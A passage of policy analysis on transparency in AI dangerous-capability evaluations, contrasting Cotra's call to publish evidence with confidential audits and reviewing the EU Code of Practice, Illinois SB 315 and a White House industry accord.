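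In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing and verification. Companies' safety claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute, she says, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She adds that if an evaluator publishes only an overall judgement, nobody can tell whether it investigated well. She wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views, companies can learn from one another, and readers can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

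Her argument is about loss of control, and it applies better to some questions about dangerous-capability scores than to others. An auditor can verify a claim that a model answered 180 of 322 questions correctly and can use standard methods to check the score's interval. No settled method exists for deciding whether elicitation was good enough. On that question, the public learns little from an auditor's approval alone and much more from a record of what the auditor tried.

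Brundage and colleagues' case for confidential audits is most convincing for biology, where publishing the evidence could itself cause harm. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some material, and notes that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out the prompts and code. Their main disagreement is over whether evaluators should primarily produce a verdict or the evidence for one. Evaluators can satisfy both sides by publishing the counts behind a score.

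### The EU code, Illinois law and White House accord

Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter calls for evaluations with high scientific rigour, including internal validity (freedom from errors of method) and reproducibility, and for elicitation that at least matches what realistic misusers could achieve. As AVERI notes, signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time. The Code does not specify what adequate access means in practice, so a developer and an evaluator could each cite it in their own favour in a dispute over whether the evaluator may fine-tune the model.

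An evaluation can be reproducible under these commitments even if the public cannot reproduce it. A contracted team might rerun it successfully with private questions and software, but readers would have to trust the team's report.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission an independent compliance audit every year and publish a high-level summary. Compliance audits check whether a company did what it was obliged to do. If a developer's policy promises only to test for dangerous capabilities before release, an auditor could confirm that the developer did so without recomputing any uncertainty intervals. A policy that promised labelled intervals and a log of elicitation attempts would give the auditor more specific commitments to check.

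In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. OpenAI presents its November agreements as partly fulfilling that pledge. The assessments under those agreements cover alignment and safeguards, so a company can count such assessments toward the accord even if no outside auditor checks its capability scores.
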